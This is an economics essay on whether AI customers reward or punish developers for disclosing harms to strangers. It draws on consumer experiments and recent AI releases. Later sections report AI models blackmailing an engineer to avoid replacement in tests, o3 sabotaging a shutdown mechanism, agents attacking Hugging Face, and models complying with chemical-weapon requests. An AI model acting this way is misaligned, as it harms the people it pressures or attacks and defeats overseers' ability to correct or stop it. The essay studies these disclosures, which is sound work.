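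Surveys had suggested much more generosity. Hainmueller and colleagues cite one in which over 75% of American coffee buyers said they would pay at least 50 cents more per pound for Fair Trade coffee. Farmers received 20 cents per pound above the market price. Taken literally, those answers imply an α of 2.5, meaning that people valued a farmer's money two and a half times as much as their own. Certification also brings farmers other benefits, such as credit before the harvest, but respondents were more likely expressing approval of a good cause without knowing how much money reached farmers.

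Rode, Hogarth and Le Menestrel (2008), as summarised by Pigors and Rockenbach, found something similar in an experiment with real money. One of three sellers paid an extra amount per unit to a charity fighting child labour. Many consumers paid this seller a premium larger than the donation, although the charity would have received more if they had bought the cheap product and donated the difference themselves. People who buy this way seem to be paying for the satisfaction of buying responsibly, which a seller may be able to provide without doing much good.

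What people say they would pay for still has some connection with what they buy. Pigors and Rockenbach asked participants how much extra they would pay for products made under better social or environmental conditions, and scored the answers from 0 to 8. On average, each extra point went with a 3.4 percentage point increase in how often a consumer bought the more responsible product. But the answers explained only about 4% of the variation between people, so a survey in which most AI customers say they would pay for safety would be weak evidence that they will.

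### Products that protect the buyer too

Organic food is a poor guide to α, because many people buy it for their own health or for the taste. Americans spent about forty times as much on certified organic products as on Fair Trade goods in 2011, according to Hainmueller and colleagues. Self-interest can't explain the whole gap, because organic certification is older and covers more kinds of product, but counting organic sales as concern for farm workers or wildlife would badly overestimate it.

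Insecure home devices also involve both motives. In 2016, attackers used a program called Mirai to take over internet-connected cameras, video recorders and routers, largely by trying factory-set passwords. Antonakakis and colleagues (2017) estimated in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* that it controlled about 600,000 devices at its peak. That October, attackers used infected devices to flood Dyn, a company that helped direct internet traffic, and many Americans could not reach sites such as Twitter and Netflix. The devices mostly kept working, so their owners had little reason to notice that the devices were part of an attack.

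Buyers had put little pressure on manufacturers to prevent this, but few of them could have known which camera was secure. Johnson, Blythe and colleagues (2020), in *The impact of IoT security labelling on consumer product choice and willingness to pay*, tested whether labels would change what people chose. Participants in a choice experiment were more likely to pick a device with a security label, unless the label implied weak security. They would have paid as much for two of the labels as for premium functions. However, a stranger who breaks into a camera can also spy on its owner, so we can't tell from these figures how much people would have paid for the sake of others.

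A strong password on a camera protects both the owner and the people an infected camera might attack, so the manufacturer doesn't need to know which of them the buyer wants to protect. Some AI safety measures work the same way. A developer that makes its assistant harder to hijack protects the customer's files as well as outsiders, and can advertise the improvement to selfish customers. But selfish customers have almost no reason to pay for a model that refuses to help design a pathogen.

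### Products that protect the buyer at strangers' expense

A heavy car protects its occupants but endangers the people it hits. Using police accident reports from eight American states between 1989 and 2008, Anderson and Auffhammer (2014) found in *Pounds that Kill* that when the striking vehicle was 1,000 pounds heavier, the risk of a death in the struck vehicle rose by 40 to 50%. NBER's *Vehicle Weight and Automotive Fatalities*, a summary of an earlier version of the study, puts the average probability of a death in a collision at 0.19%, so the increase is roughly one extra death per thousand collisions.

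A heavier car makes its own driver safer by about as much as it makes other people less safe. A buyer who valued strangers' safety as much as their own (an α of 1) would therefore see no safety advantage in extra weight. Yet the average American car gained nearly 1,000 pounds after the early 1980s, and Anderson and Auffhammer estimate that excess weight imposes costs of $136 billion a year on other people, or $586 per vehicle.

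These sales figures are weak evidence about α. A buyer with an α below 1 would still see some gain in safety from a heavier car, and she may also want the space. Anderson and Auffhammer calculate that a tax reflecting the danger to others would add about $200 a year to the cost of choosing a mid-size SUV over a mid-size sedan. A buyer with an α of 0.1 would act as if the SUV cost $20 a year more, which would rarely change her mind. We therefore can't use car sales to tell mild concern from complete indifference, and many buyers have probably never thought about the danger at all.

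*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016) reports six online surveys in the United States about self-driving cars that might have to choose between saving their passengers and saving pedestrians. In one survey, 76% of participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Participants wanted other people to buy cars programmed that way, but preferred to ride in cars that protected their passengers at all costs. Anyone who won't accept a given risk of death to spare ten strangers the same risk each values each stranger's life at less than a tenth of her own.

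The questions were hypothetical, and a car's passengers may include the buyer's children, so people could give more weight to strangers when the losses are ordinary. But the surveys also give some reason to doubt that people who won't protect strangers as customers will do so as voters. Participants approved of cars that sacrifice passengers for the greater good, yet they opposed laws requiring cars to do this and said such a law would make them less likely to buy a self-driving car.

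### When the harm is a hundred times larger

The formula for what a buyer will pay assumes that her concern grows in proportion to the harm. Desvousges and colleagues (1993) tested this by asking people how much their households would pay for nets to stop birds from dying in ponds of waste oil. Some participants read that the nets would save 2,000 birds a year, some 20,000 and some 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88.

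Economists have argued ever since about whether this result reflects people's values or a badly designed survey. Richard Carson's 1997 review of such surveys found that most detected higher payments for larger benefits, which is a much weaker result than payments rising in proportion. Hainmueller and colleagues cite some evidence from real sales, a study of eBay by Elfenbein and McManus (2010) in which buyers paid a larger premium when the seller gave more of the price to charity. The consumers in Cologne also responded to differences of a few points in wages when they could compare two firms side by side. In the bird survey, each person saw only one number, with nothing to compare it to.

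If AI customers behaved like the people in the bird survey, developers would gain little by proving that their models were much safer than others. Suppose customers would pay $88 less for a harmful model than for a harmless one, and $80 less for a model that did a hundredth as much harm. A developer that proved it had cut the harm by 99% would recover only $8, or 9% of the $88. If α were constant, the discount would shrink in proportion to the harm, and the developer would recover 99% of it.

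Catastrophic risks add a second difficulty because their probability is usually small. Hammitt and Graham (1999) found that the amount people said they would pay to reduce risks to their own health also tended to rise less than proportionally with the reduction in probability. A customer may therefore react in much the same way to a one in a thousand chance of a disaster as to a one in a million chance. If the disaster would kill a million people, the expected deaths are a thousand at the higher probability and one at the lower.

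Customers' reactions can be strong even if they don't grow with the size of the harm. A customer who would pay $88 to avoid any part in a catastrophe could put more pressure on developers than one with a small but constant α who is considering a minor harm. But like the buyer who only wants clean hands, she would give developers little reason to report exactly how dangerous a model is. Side-by-side comparisons of models on the same tests might help, since people seem to judge amounts better when they can compare two.

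### What carries over to AI

Competition probably matters for AI much as it did in Cologne. When two assistants are similar in price and quality, a customer can leave the more dangerous one without giving up much, so even slight concern for strangers may decide her choice. If one developer is well ahead of the others, customers must give up a better product to leave it, and the experiments with a single firm suggest that few will do so.

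However, the α of 0.4 to 0.65 from Cologne is probably too high for AI, because the consumers there knew the exact wage and who received it. In the competitive markets, wages were highest for workers who could show consumers a happy or unhappy face, even though they could exaggerate. AI customers can't see a similar signal from someone who might die in a future pandemic.

AI customers are also less directly responsible for the harm. In the Swiss and Chinese markets, a bystander lost money because a particular consumer bought a particular product. If someone uses an AI assistant to attack a hospital, a customer who pays for the same assistant to draft letters may reasonably blame the attacker and the developer before herself. But the consumers in Cologne rewarded firms for wages that their purchases didn't affect in that round, so some people will judge a company's conduct even when they play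 no direct part in the harm.

Customers also can't learn about dangers to strangers by using a product. An AI assistant's user will notice some of its wrong answers and can cancel, but she could use it for years without finding out whether it would help somebody make a weapon. Hainmueller and colleagues explain that sellers find it hard to make credible claims about qualities that buyers never observe, and that an independent certifier can solve this problem. Fair Trade coffee has such a certifier, but AI customers often have to rely on tests that the developer itself ran and reported.

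It is harder for customers to punish a developer for not disclosing AI risks than to reward a company for selling Fair Trade coffee, because they can see the Fair Trade label but must first notice that a disclosure is missing.

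## Whether buyers look for such information and read silence as bad news

A buyer who notices a missing test result puts pressure on the developer only if she suspects the result was bad. In experiments, many people don't suspect that hidden information is bad, even when it affects their own earnings.

### How people read silence in the laboratory

Jin and colleagues turned the unraveling argument into a simple game. A sender sees a secret number from 1 to 5 and can show it to a receiver or say nothing, but can't lie about it. The receiver then guesses the number. The receiver earns more if the guess is accurate, and the sender earns more if it is high. By Grossman's reasoning, a receiver who isn't shown the number should guess 1.

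Senders showed high numbers and hid low ones. How much they hid depended on how they expected receivers to react, and their expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers weren't sceptical enough, and senders took advantage of this.

Farina and Leccese (2025), in *Hiding a Flaw?*, ran a version of the same game. Senders revealed only 16.5% of the 1s and 2s, compared with 57.2% of all numbers. If each number came up equally often, nearly four-fifths of the hidden numbers were 1s or 2s. Receivers still guessed about 3 when the number was hidden, the average of all five numbers, as though senders were equally likely to hide any of them.

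Mistakes like this would greatly lower the disclosure threshold. In the earlier example, expected harm was spread evenly between $0 and $100. Buyers who learn nothing from silence will treat every silent product as if it did the average harm of $50, so a seller discloses only if α(50 − h) ≥ c. The threshold becomes t = 50 − c/α, half of what it was with sceptical buyers. Even if disclosure is free, only half of sellers disclose. With α at 0.2 and c at $5, the share of sellers who disclose falls from 50% to 25%. The developer of the most dangerous product also does better, because the product sells for $10 less than a proven harmless one instead of $15 less.

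People can learn to be more suspicious of silence. Farina and Leccese note that participants behaved more as the theory predicts when Jin and colleagues gave them feedback after each round, and that older experiments found the same. But AI customers don't see the results of weapons tests that a developer withholds, so they have little chance to learn what its silence meant.

Farina and Leccese also tested what happens when a sender has two numbers and can reveal one, both or neither. A developer that publishes its error rates but leaves out its weapons tests is in a similar position. Senders expected a visible gap to make receivers suspicious, and they revealed 33.4% of the 1s and 2s, twice as many as before. However, receivers' guesses about hidden numbers stayed close to 3. Developers might likewise fill a gap in a system card because they fear it will look suspicious, but that fear may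 fade once they see that customers don't react.

Buyers' failure to read silence as bad news only partly explains why sellers withhold information. In an experiment by Benndorf, Kübler and Normann (2015), cited by Farina and Leccese, some participants withheld information even though a computer played the receiver, so they could not hope to fool a naive person.

### Tests that few customers can interpret

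Publishing a test result does little for a developer if customers don't know what it means. Fishman and Hagerty (2003), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure in Markets with Informed and Uninformed Customers*, showed that sellers may stay silent if too few customers would understand a disclosure. A law requiring disclosure would then help the customers who understand, make no difference to the others and hurt the seller.

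An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen even if disclosure is free. Suppose an assistant is worth $200 to every buyer before counting harm to others, α is 0.2, and silent products do $50 of harm on average. Sceptical buyers will pay $190 for a silent product. A developer that proves its assistant harmless can charge $200, but only to buyers who understand the proof. The rest will still pay only $190, unless they take the higher price as a sign of safety. If one buyer in ten understands, charging $200 would gain the developer $10 from each of those buyers but lose it the other nine-tenths of its customers. The higher price would pay off only if more than 95% of buyers understood the proof. That threshold is so high because the buyers are otherwise identical, and it would be lower in a more varied market.

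Nobody seems to know how many AI customers can interpret a test of weapons-related capability, but the share is probably small. Readers would have to know whether the developer tested the model before or after adding safeguards. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue that readers need both results, because the first shows what the model could do if somebody got around the safeguards and the second shows whether the safeguards work. They found that most companies reported only one of the two.

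Bowen and colleagues tested four models, including OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o, which both answered 70–75% of questions about potentially dangerous chemistry correctly. When the questions were rewritten as requests that somebody building a chemical weapon might make, GPT-4o complied with half of them and o1 with fewer than 15%. Someone who saw only the knowledge scores would have thought the two models equally dangerous. The researchers call the test a proof of concept and not a formal safety evaluation, so even a careful reader couldn't infer from it how much either model would help a real attacker.

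Length is another obstacle. The system card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 ran to 120 pages. In a later experiment, Jin, Luca and Martin required senders to report their information truthfully but let them choose how complicated to make the report. Senders chose complexity more than half the time, and they usually benefited because receivers misread complicated reports. The receivers understood why somebody might send a complicated report, but they overestimated their ability to interpret it. A long system card may just be thorough, however, since a developer that runs many tests has a lot to report.

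Disclosure laws may not solve this problem. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites Ben-Shahar and Schneider, who argue that most people find the large amount of information in mandatory disclosures neither understandable nor useful.

### Preferring not to know

Some buyers who could understand the information may avoid it because it would make a convenient purchase feel wrong. The best-known evidence comes from *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007). In the basic version of the experiment, participants chose between $6 for themselves with $1 for a stranger, and $5 for each. About three-quarters chose the equal split, giving up $1 so that the stranger would get $4 more, which implies an α of at least 0.25.

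In another version, participants knew what they would earn but not what the stranger would get. Taking the $6 was equally likely to leave the stranger with $1 or $5, and participants could find out which for free by clicking a button. About 44% didn't click. When the payoffs were in fact the same as in the basic version, only 38% of participants chose the equal split. Many who had looked generous in the basic version were apparently unwilling to take the $6 when they knew it was unfair, but willing when they could avoid knowing. *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Larson and Capra, 2009) confirmed the result with a double-blind design.

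Sharing responsibility had a similar effect. Marginal Revolution's *Moral Wiggle Room* (2006) describes a version of the experiment in which the stranger got the bad outcome only if two participants both chose the selfish option, and each became much more likely to choose it. An AI developer's customers also share responsibility with millions of others.

Consumers also avoid information about the ethical attributes of products, such as labour practices and animal testing. *Willful ignorance*, a University of Texas dissertation, reports a series of studies on this avoidance. Ehrich and Irwin (2005), in *Willful Ignorance in the Request for Product Attribute Information*, found that people asked for such information less often than they used it when it was given to them, partly because they didn't want to feel bad. Even people who cared about the issue sometimes avoided asking.

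Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Ignorance by Choice*, combined the results of 22 papers with about 6,500 participants. When people could avoid learning how their choice affected someone else, 40% did so. Having that option made people 15.6 percentage points less likely to act generously. People who chose to learn the effect were about seven percentage points more likely to act generously than people who were told automatically. Some of those who chose not to learn it therefore probably cared little about the other person, rather than wanting to avoid guilt.

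If 40% of AI customers avoided reading about dangers to strangers, and the price followed the average customer's concern, an α of 0.2 would fall to 0.12. With c at $5, the share of sellers disclosing would then drop from 50% to 17%. This estimate may be too pessimistic, because some of those customers would already have had an α near zero. In the Cologne market experiment, having to ask for the exact wage made almost no difference when two firms competed.

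AI customers who never open a system card probably aren't deliberately avoiding information about harm to others. In experiments, participants are told that a stranger's money is at stake and given a button to find out how their choice affects it. Most people choosing an AI assistant get no such prompt, so ignorance is likely to be more common than in the experiments, and less wilful. Customers who hadn't thought about the risks might respond to a short warning at the point of sale, but those avoiding the subject might switch to a product without one.

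### An AI market with hidden quality

In the experiment by Erlei and colleagues, 330 participants each made 30 decisions about whether a picture showed skin cancer, whether to approve a loan and whether a hotel review was genuine. They could make each decision themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems. They earned about ten cents for each correct answer and bore the loss from a bad choice themselves.

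Three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad. Some participants knew nothing about any system's quality, while others saw the systems' accuracy scores. The scores were an imperfect guide because a third of the bad systems scored high despite using poor data. A smaller group, which faced nine bad systems, also saw the data quality, so they could always identify the good one.

Participants who saw accuracy scores didn't use AI more often, but they chose better systems. Each correct answer earned 30 coins. Compared with participants who saw nothing, those who saw accuracy scores earned 36 more coins per task when three systems were bad and 24 more when six were bad. When nine were bad, the gain was too small to be statistically reliable. Seeing both scores was worth 91 coins.

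Without quality information, participants overestimated the number of bad systems when there were three and underestimated it when there were six or nine. Their estimates barely improved, even though they found out after every decision whether the answer was right. When nine systems were bad, participants who saw no scores or only accuracy scores still handed over about a third of their decisions to the systems, although they could generally expect to do better alone.

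The experiment can't show how customers interpret a missing system card, because participants never judged a seller that kept quiet while others disclosed. But participants trusted unknown systems too much even with money at stake and 30 rounds of feedback. People choosing between AI models that endanger only strangers have neither that incentive nor that feedback, so they are unlikely to be more suspicious.

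### Releases without safety documents

Several developers have in effect tested how the market reacts to missing safety information. Google published the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model in March 2025, and an AI governance expert called the card "meager" (Goldman, 2025, *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*). In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it wasn't a "frontier" model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published a model card in August.

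None of these companies obviously lost customers. Google said its Gemini app had 400 million monthly users in May 2025 and 450 million in July. Bowen and colleagues found no reported safety evaluation for R1, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, but within about a week of R1's release in January 2025, DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store.

These figures are weak evidence, because the number of users might have grown even faster if the documents had arrived on time. If only 3% of customers (roughly what Fair Trade's share of American coffee sales was) cared enough to leave, growth this large would hide the loss. GPT-4.1 is hard to judge because OpenAI first offered it only to software developers and doesn't publish sales for each model. DeepSeek's app was free, so suspicious users couldn't demand a discount. Still, the figures make it unlikely that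 large numbers of customers read a missing document as a sign of danger and left.

### The developer that reported blackmail

Anthropic drew far more attention by disclosing than these companies did by staying silent. In May 2025, its system card for Claude Opus 4 described a test in which the model worked for a fictional company and could read its emails. The emails showed that the company was about to replace the model and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The scenario left the model little choice except to accept replacement or resort to manipulation, and it often threatened to reveal the affair.

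Goldman describes prominent headlines saying that the model "resorted to blackmail". Anthropic also faced a backlash on social media over a test in which the model reported unethical users to the authorities. Some critics said the results made people distrust both the model and the company. Goldman thought other developers might respond by disclosing less.

A month later, Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), which reported similar tests of 16 models from several developers. In one test, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each resorted to blackmail 96% of the time. The rate was 80% for GPT-4.1, the model released without a system card, and 79% for DeepSeek's R1. So the behaviour was common across the industry, but the first headlines had linked it to the one developer that reported it.

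This is the reverse of unraveling. In Grossman's model, buyers know that any box might be empty, so a seller's silence worries them. Most people reading about Claude had presumably never thought about blackmail by an AI model, and other developers' silence gave them no reason to start. If buyers assume that a product is harmless when its developer says nothing, a developer that discloses any harm lowers the price it can charge, even when disclosure costs nothing.

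*Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness* (Li, Peitz and Zhao, 2014) models a single seller whose product might have a bad side effect. Some consumers know this and others have never considered it. The more unaware consumers there are, the less likely the seller is to disclose. It discloses more if it can inform the aware consumers without alerting the rest. A long technical document does this fairly well if only specialists read it, but a newspaper headline about it reaches the unaware consumers too.

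The headlines don't seem to have cost Anthropic much business. The company said its annualised revenue grew from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to more than $5 billion by August. Customers had many other reasons to buy, so this doesn't prove that the disclosure was harmless, but it suggests that bad press loses developers fewer sales than they might fear. This growth is also consistent with customers paying little attention to safety news of any kind, in which case disclosure would have gained Anthropic few customers too.

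Bad press probably does less harm when more developers disclose, because a fifth report of blackmail attracts little attention. Developers could therefore all stay silent even though each would be willing to disclose if the others did.

### Whether disclosure is spreading

Researchers at Stanford and other universities publish the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models. The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that it had fallen to about 40. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14.

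Part of the fall comes from changes to the index. The 2025 edition had new criteria and covered Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, so the averages aren't directly comparable. The index also covers much more than danger to outsiders, including training data and computing power. Shen and colleagues complain that it isn't clear what effect more openness on each criterion should have. Still, if customers were punishing silence, we would expect scores to rise as AI companies compete for more revenue, and scores haven't risen.

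Wan and colleagues suggest that the leading developers, most of which scored in the middle, want to avoid the embarrassment of a low score but have little reason to aim for a high one. We would expect this if outsiders notice only the lowest scorers. A developer would then disclose enough not to stand out, and how much that takes would depend on what its competitors disclose.

### Readers who act for customers

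Customers can learn what a system card contains without reading it, because a journalist, an analyst or a rival can read it and report on it. Similarly, share prices respond to what company accounts contain, even though few investors study the accounts line by line.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher whom Goldman quotes, says the people who need this information are those who, like him, try to keep track of AI so that it doesn't cause major unintended harm. He calls them a minority, but a minority can inform a large public and produce information that developers haven't disclosed. Without OpenAI's help, Bowen and colleagues measured how readily GPT-4o answers dangerous requests. Palisade Research, which studies dangerous capabilities in AI, reported in May 2025 that OpenAI's o3 had sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down.

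Rivals also sometimes notice silence. After xAI released Grok 4 without a system card, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised the company, and xAI published a card the following month. We can't tell whether the criticism prompted this, but it seems a likelier cause than lost sales.

Evidence from the film industry suggests that buyers can overlook a seller's silence even in markets with expert reviewers. Studios sometimes refuse to show a film to critics before it opens, usually because it isn't very good. Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2012), in *To Review or Not to Review?*, report that withholding a film in this way raises its American box-office revenue by 20–30% compared with similar films that critics could review. Cinema-goers evidently don't assume the worst when reviews are missing, even though a bad film affects them directly.

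Reviewers of AI models face a harder task, because they have to interest people in dangers to somebody else. They are also more likely to write about a model that blackmails an engineer than about one whose developer hasn't published a test result. For silence to lose a developer customers, reviewers would have to compare developers on the same list of tests and show the gaps where customers would see them before buying. Restaurant hygiene grades work this way. Erlei and colleagues cite research showing that prominent grades improved hygiene and drew customers to cleaner restaurants. Diners had a selfish reason to look at the grades, though, and a customer choosing an AI model has no such reason to look up its score on a weapons test.

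## When a dangerous model is also a more useful one

An AI model that can break into computers can also find security flaws in its owner's software, and it is probably good at programming in general. Customers who read about such a danger may therefore want the model more. By contrast, restaurants don't advertise bad hygiene grades, because a dirty kitchen doesn't improve the food.

The earlier examples treated harm to others as something that brought the buyer no benefit. Suppose instead that a capability is worth b dollars to a buyer and causes k dollars of expected harm to other people. If buyers assume that a model lacks the capability until its developer proves otherwise, disclosure changes the price by

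b − αk.

The price therefore rises whenever b is greater than αk. If b is $20 and k is $50, the capability does more harm than good, but buyers pay less for the model only if α is above 0.4. The average α in the Cologne market experiment was roughly 0.4, which is probably too high for AI. If α is 0.2, buyers pay $10 more for the dangerous model.

The value of b varies a lot between customers and may be highest for criminals. A security firm that gained $200 from the same capability would object only if its α were above 4. A novelist who gains nothing from it will pay less if she cares about strangers at all.

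### Silence as a sign of weakness

Suppose models are spread evenly between having none of this capability and having all of it, and their benefit and harm rise in proportion to it. Suppose also that buyers are sceptical of developers who don't disclose, and that disclosure costs $1.

| Weight on others' harm (α) | Price change for the full capability | Who discloses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +$20 | the most dangerous 90% |
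| 0.2 | +$10 | the most dangerous 80% |
| 0.4 | $0 | nobody |
| 0.6 | −$10 | the least dangerous 80% |
| 1 | −$30 | the least dangerous 93% |

When α is below 0.4, unraveling starts with the most dangerous model, and buyers take silence to mean that a model is weak. Completely selfish buyers get more disclosure than buyers with an α of 0.2. A campaign that made customers care somewhat more about strangers could therefore reduce disclosure before increasing it.

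Outsiders benefit from this disclosure if it helps them protect themselves. But developers also earn money by creating the danger. At an α of 0.2, a developer earns $10 by adding a capability that does $50 of harm to others.

A developer can also gain by exaggerating. If it convinced these buyers that a weak model had the full capability, it could charge $10 more. Grossman ruled out such lies, but AI customers often can't check a developer's claims about danger before they buy.

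### When silence is safest

A developer may not know whether its audience will welcome what it discloses. *Silence is safest* (Bond and Zeng, 2022) shows that some firms in this position stay silent if they also dislike risk. A firm that cared only about its average payoff would still disclose if it expected to gain, and the usual unraveling would follow.

Their example involves investors, some of whom like volatile cash flows while others don't. In an AI version, some customers might pay $120 for the model with the strongest hacking skills and $100 for the one with the weakest, while cautious customers would pay the reverse. A developer at either extreme that discloses gets $100 or $120, depending on which kind of customer it meets. If equal numbers of developers at each extreme stay silent, customers can't tell them apart, and both kinds of customer pay $110. Silence brings in the same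 amount on average, without the uncertainty. A developer with a middling model gets $110 from either kind of customer, so disclosing doesn't make its price uncertain.

In an earlier summary of their work, Bond and Zeng cite research showing that top business schools are the least likely to disclose their rankings and middling ones the most likely, though a famous school may simply not need to advertise. Giulia Sargiacomo, a doctoral student in accounting, has presented evidence on climate disclosure that fits the theory more closely. Companies with extreme environmental records said less and were vaguer when they were unsure what their institutional investors wanted.

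AI developers also face mixed audiences, because a capability that attracts a security firm may alarm a regulator. Bond and Zeng find that firms disclose less when rules require any disclosure to go to everyone at once. A developer might likewise tell a few customers or officials about a capability that it wouldn't announce publicly.

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI publicised their dangerous models, although the theory suggests that the developers with the most dangerous models would be among those that keep quiet. They may have been fairly confident that the customers who mattered to them would approve. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree*, Anthropic had also briefed senior American officials beforehand, which probably made the officials' reaction easier to predict.

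### The scramble for Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview in *Project Glasswing* (2026) and said it didn't plan to make the model generally available. The company claimed that AI could now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

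Anthropic gave access to the model to partners such as Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered them up to $100 million in free use. After that, they would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of text) of input and $125 per million of output. Anthropic acknowledged that the same capabilities made the model both useful and dangerous. It also attributed the model's hacking skills to its strength in coding and reasoning, so even a customer with no interest in security could take the warning as evidence of a better model.

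Many companies wanted access to Mythos. Bloomberg's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026) describes Indian payment firms asking to use it to look for weaknesses in their own systems. Reuters' *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks* (2026) quotes Deutsche Bank's chief executive, Christian Sewing, who told journalists that "everyone is trying to gain access", although he thought it right to limit access for the time being. It also reports that some banks without the model questioned whether JPMorgan had received an advantage. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations.

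Some of this demand came from government encouragement. Trump administration officials urged Wall Street banks to use Mythos to detect vulnerabilities, according to Insurance Journal's *Wall Street Banks Try Out Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The warning also gave companies a reason to buy. If attackers may soon have a similar tool, a bank has more to gain from searching its own systems first, so a greater danger to others can raise b as well as k.

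A bank that uses Mythos to repair its software also protects its depositors, so selling to that bank may reduce the expected harm to other people. Even a bank with an α of 1 would then want the model, so we can't conclude that these customers cared little about strangers. By restricting access, Anthropic could sell the model to defenders while keeping it from most of the people who might misuse it.

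### Demand for GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI planned to release the model widely but initially limit its most advanced hacking capabilities to a small group of testers.

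When the rollout began two days later, the complaints came from customers who couldn't get access. The Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Apologises For 'Messy' ChatGPT-6 Astra Rollout* describes subscribers to the expensive Pro plan flooding OpenAI employees' posts with complaints. A week after the launch, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscriptions to its $200-a-month plan because it lacked the computing capacity to serve them. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *OpenAI has paused its $200 ChatGPT sign-ups* that the company's head of product called the demand "unprecedented".

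The Critical label probably didn't cause this demand. Astra's main new feature was its ability to operate a computer as a person would, and ordinary subscribers didn't get the advanced hacking capabilities. Astra could also use up customers' allowances faster than its predecessor, which would strain OpenAI's systems even without new subscribers.

Still, the label didn't deter enough people to leave OpenAI with spare capacity. Some may have refused on principle, but other customers were waiting, so OpenAI would hardly have noticed.

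### Whether the warnings were marketing

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called Anthropic's handling of Mythos "clearly incredible marketing" and compared it to announcing a bomb and then offering to sell people a shelter for $100 million (Shopifreaks, *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos*, 2026). Altman was criticising a rival, and within five months his own company had announced a dangerous model with restricted hacking capabilities. He had faced similar jokes himself, including the columnist Matt Levine's quip, quoted in Ingram's *Anthropic's new Mythos model*, that Altman got OpenAI to a $150 billion valuation by warning that its product would destroy humanity.

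Some critics with no competing model to sell agreed. The AI researcher Gary Marcus, in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, wrote that "we were played". He objected that one test had switched off protections that a real attacker would face, and that Mythos was only an incremental improvement. Freely downloadable models could already do a fair amount of the same work in a simplified setting. For example, The Next Web reported that Stanislav Fort, founder of the security company AISLE, showed that eight much smaller models could detect a bug that Anthropic had presented as a frontier discovery.

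But an exaggerated danger can still be real. According to Reuters, the British government wrote that its AI Security Institute had found Mythos "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any model it had assessed before. The institute doesn't sell the model, so its tests are better evidence than either Anthropic's announcement or Altman's reply.

*Against credulous AI hype*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that readers should treat model releases and the accompanying documents as advertising to customers and investors, though it doesn't claim that everything in them is false. The argument applies to system cards too, since a high score on a hacking test can impress a customer as much as a high score on a programming test.

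The developers reply that their caution has put them at a disadvantage. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in October that the company had Mythos-class models in February but didn't make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards. He estimated that it "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility*. OpenAI also delayed parts of Astra's development and release. It had warned in August that it couldn't rule out Critical capabilities. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company gave that warning to be transparent with the public and security experts.

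The delays are evidence against the view that the warnings were only publicity, since a company that wanted only publicity could have issued the same warnings without delaying anything. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the main evidence of what the developers gave up is their own estimates, and a limited release can have commercial advantages. For example, Osmonbekov writes that OpenAI first gave Astra to only a handful of business customers to allow time to add computing capacity.

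The investor Gavin Baker made nearly the opposite complaint, that Amodei's warnings had fuelled a public backlash, particularly against data centres. Amodei answers in The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei defends AI warnings* (2026) that he discusses risks and benefits about equally and that the real problem is public distrust of companies, governments and the tech industry. Altman and Baker could both be right, since a warning might win customers for the developer that issues it while increasing public opposition to the whole industry.

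Sincere and cynical developers may both announce a capability that impresses customers, so we can infer little about their motives from the announcement and more from their willingness to report failures.

### Failures that impress nobody

A failed safeguard makes a model more dangerous without making it more useful. Suppose α is 0.2 and a developer has the capability from the first example, where b is $20 and k is $50. The developer gains $10 by proving it has the capability. If it then admits that its safeguards are weak and that the expected harm is $80 rather than $50, it loses $6 of that gain. A developer that cares only about profit will announce the capability and keep quiet about the safeguards, unless customers already suspect the weakness.

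Customers could know exactly how capable a model is without knowing how easily somebody could misuse it. A misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developer didn't intend, creates a similar problem. Its developer can rarely present the misbehaviour as a selling point, as Anthropic found when it reported blackmail by Claude Opus 4.

Anthropic announced what Mythos could do, but the press revealed an early failure to control access to it. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), which relied on documents and a person who feared reprisal, reported that a handful of unauthorised people began using the model on the day of the announcement. The fact that the press reported the failure first doesn't prove that Anthropic concealed it, because a developer may not know about such a failure. For example, according to The Free Press Journal, OpenAI didn't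 learn that its own agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face until Hugging Face disclosed the attack publicly.

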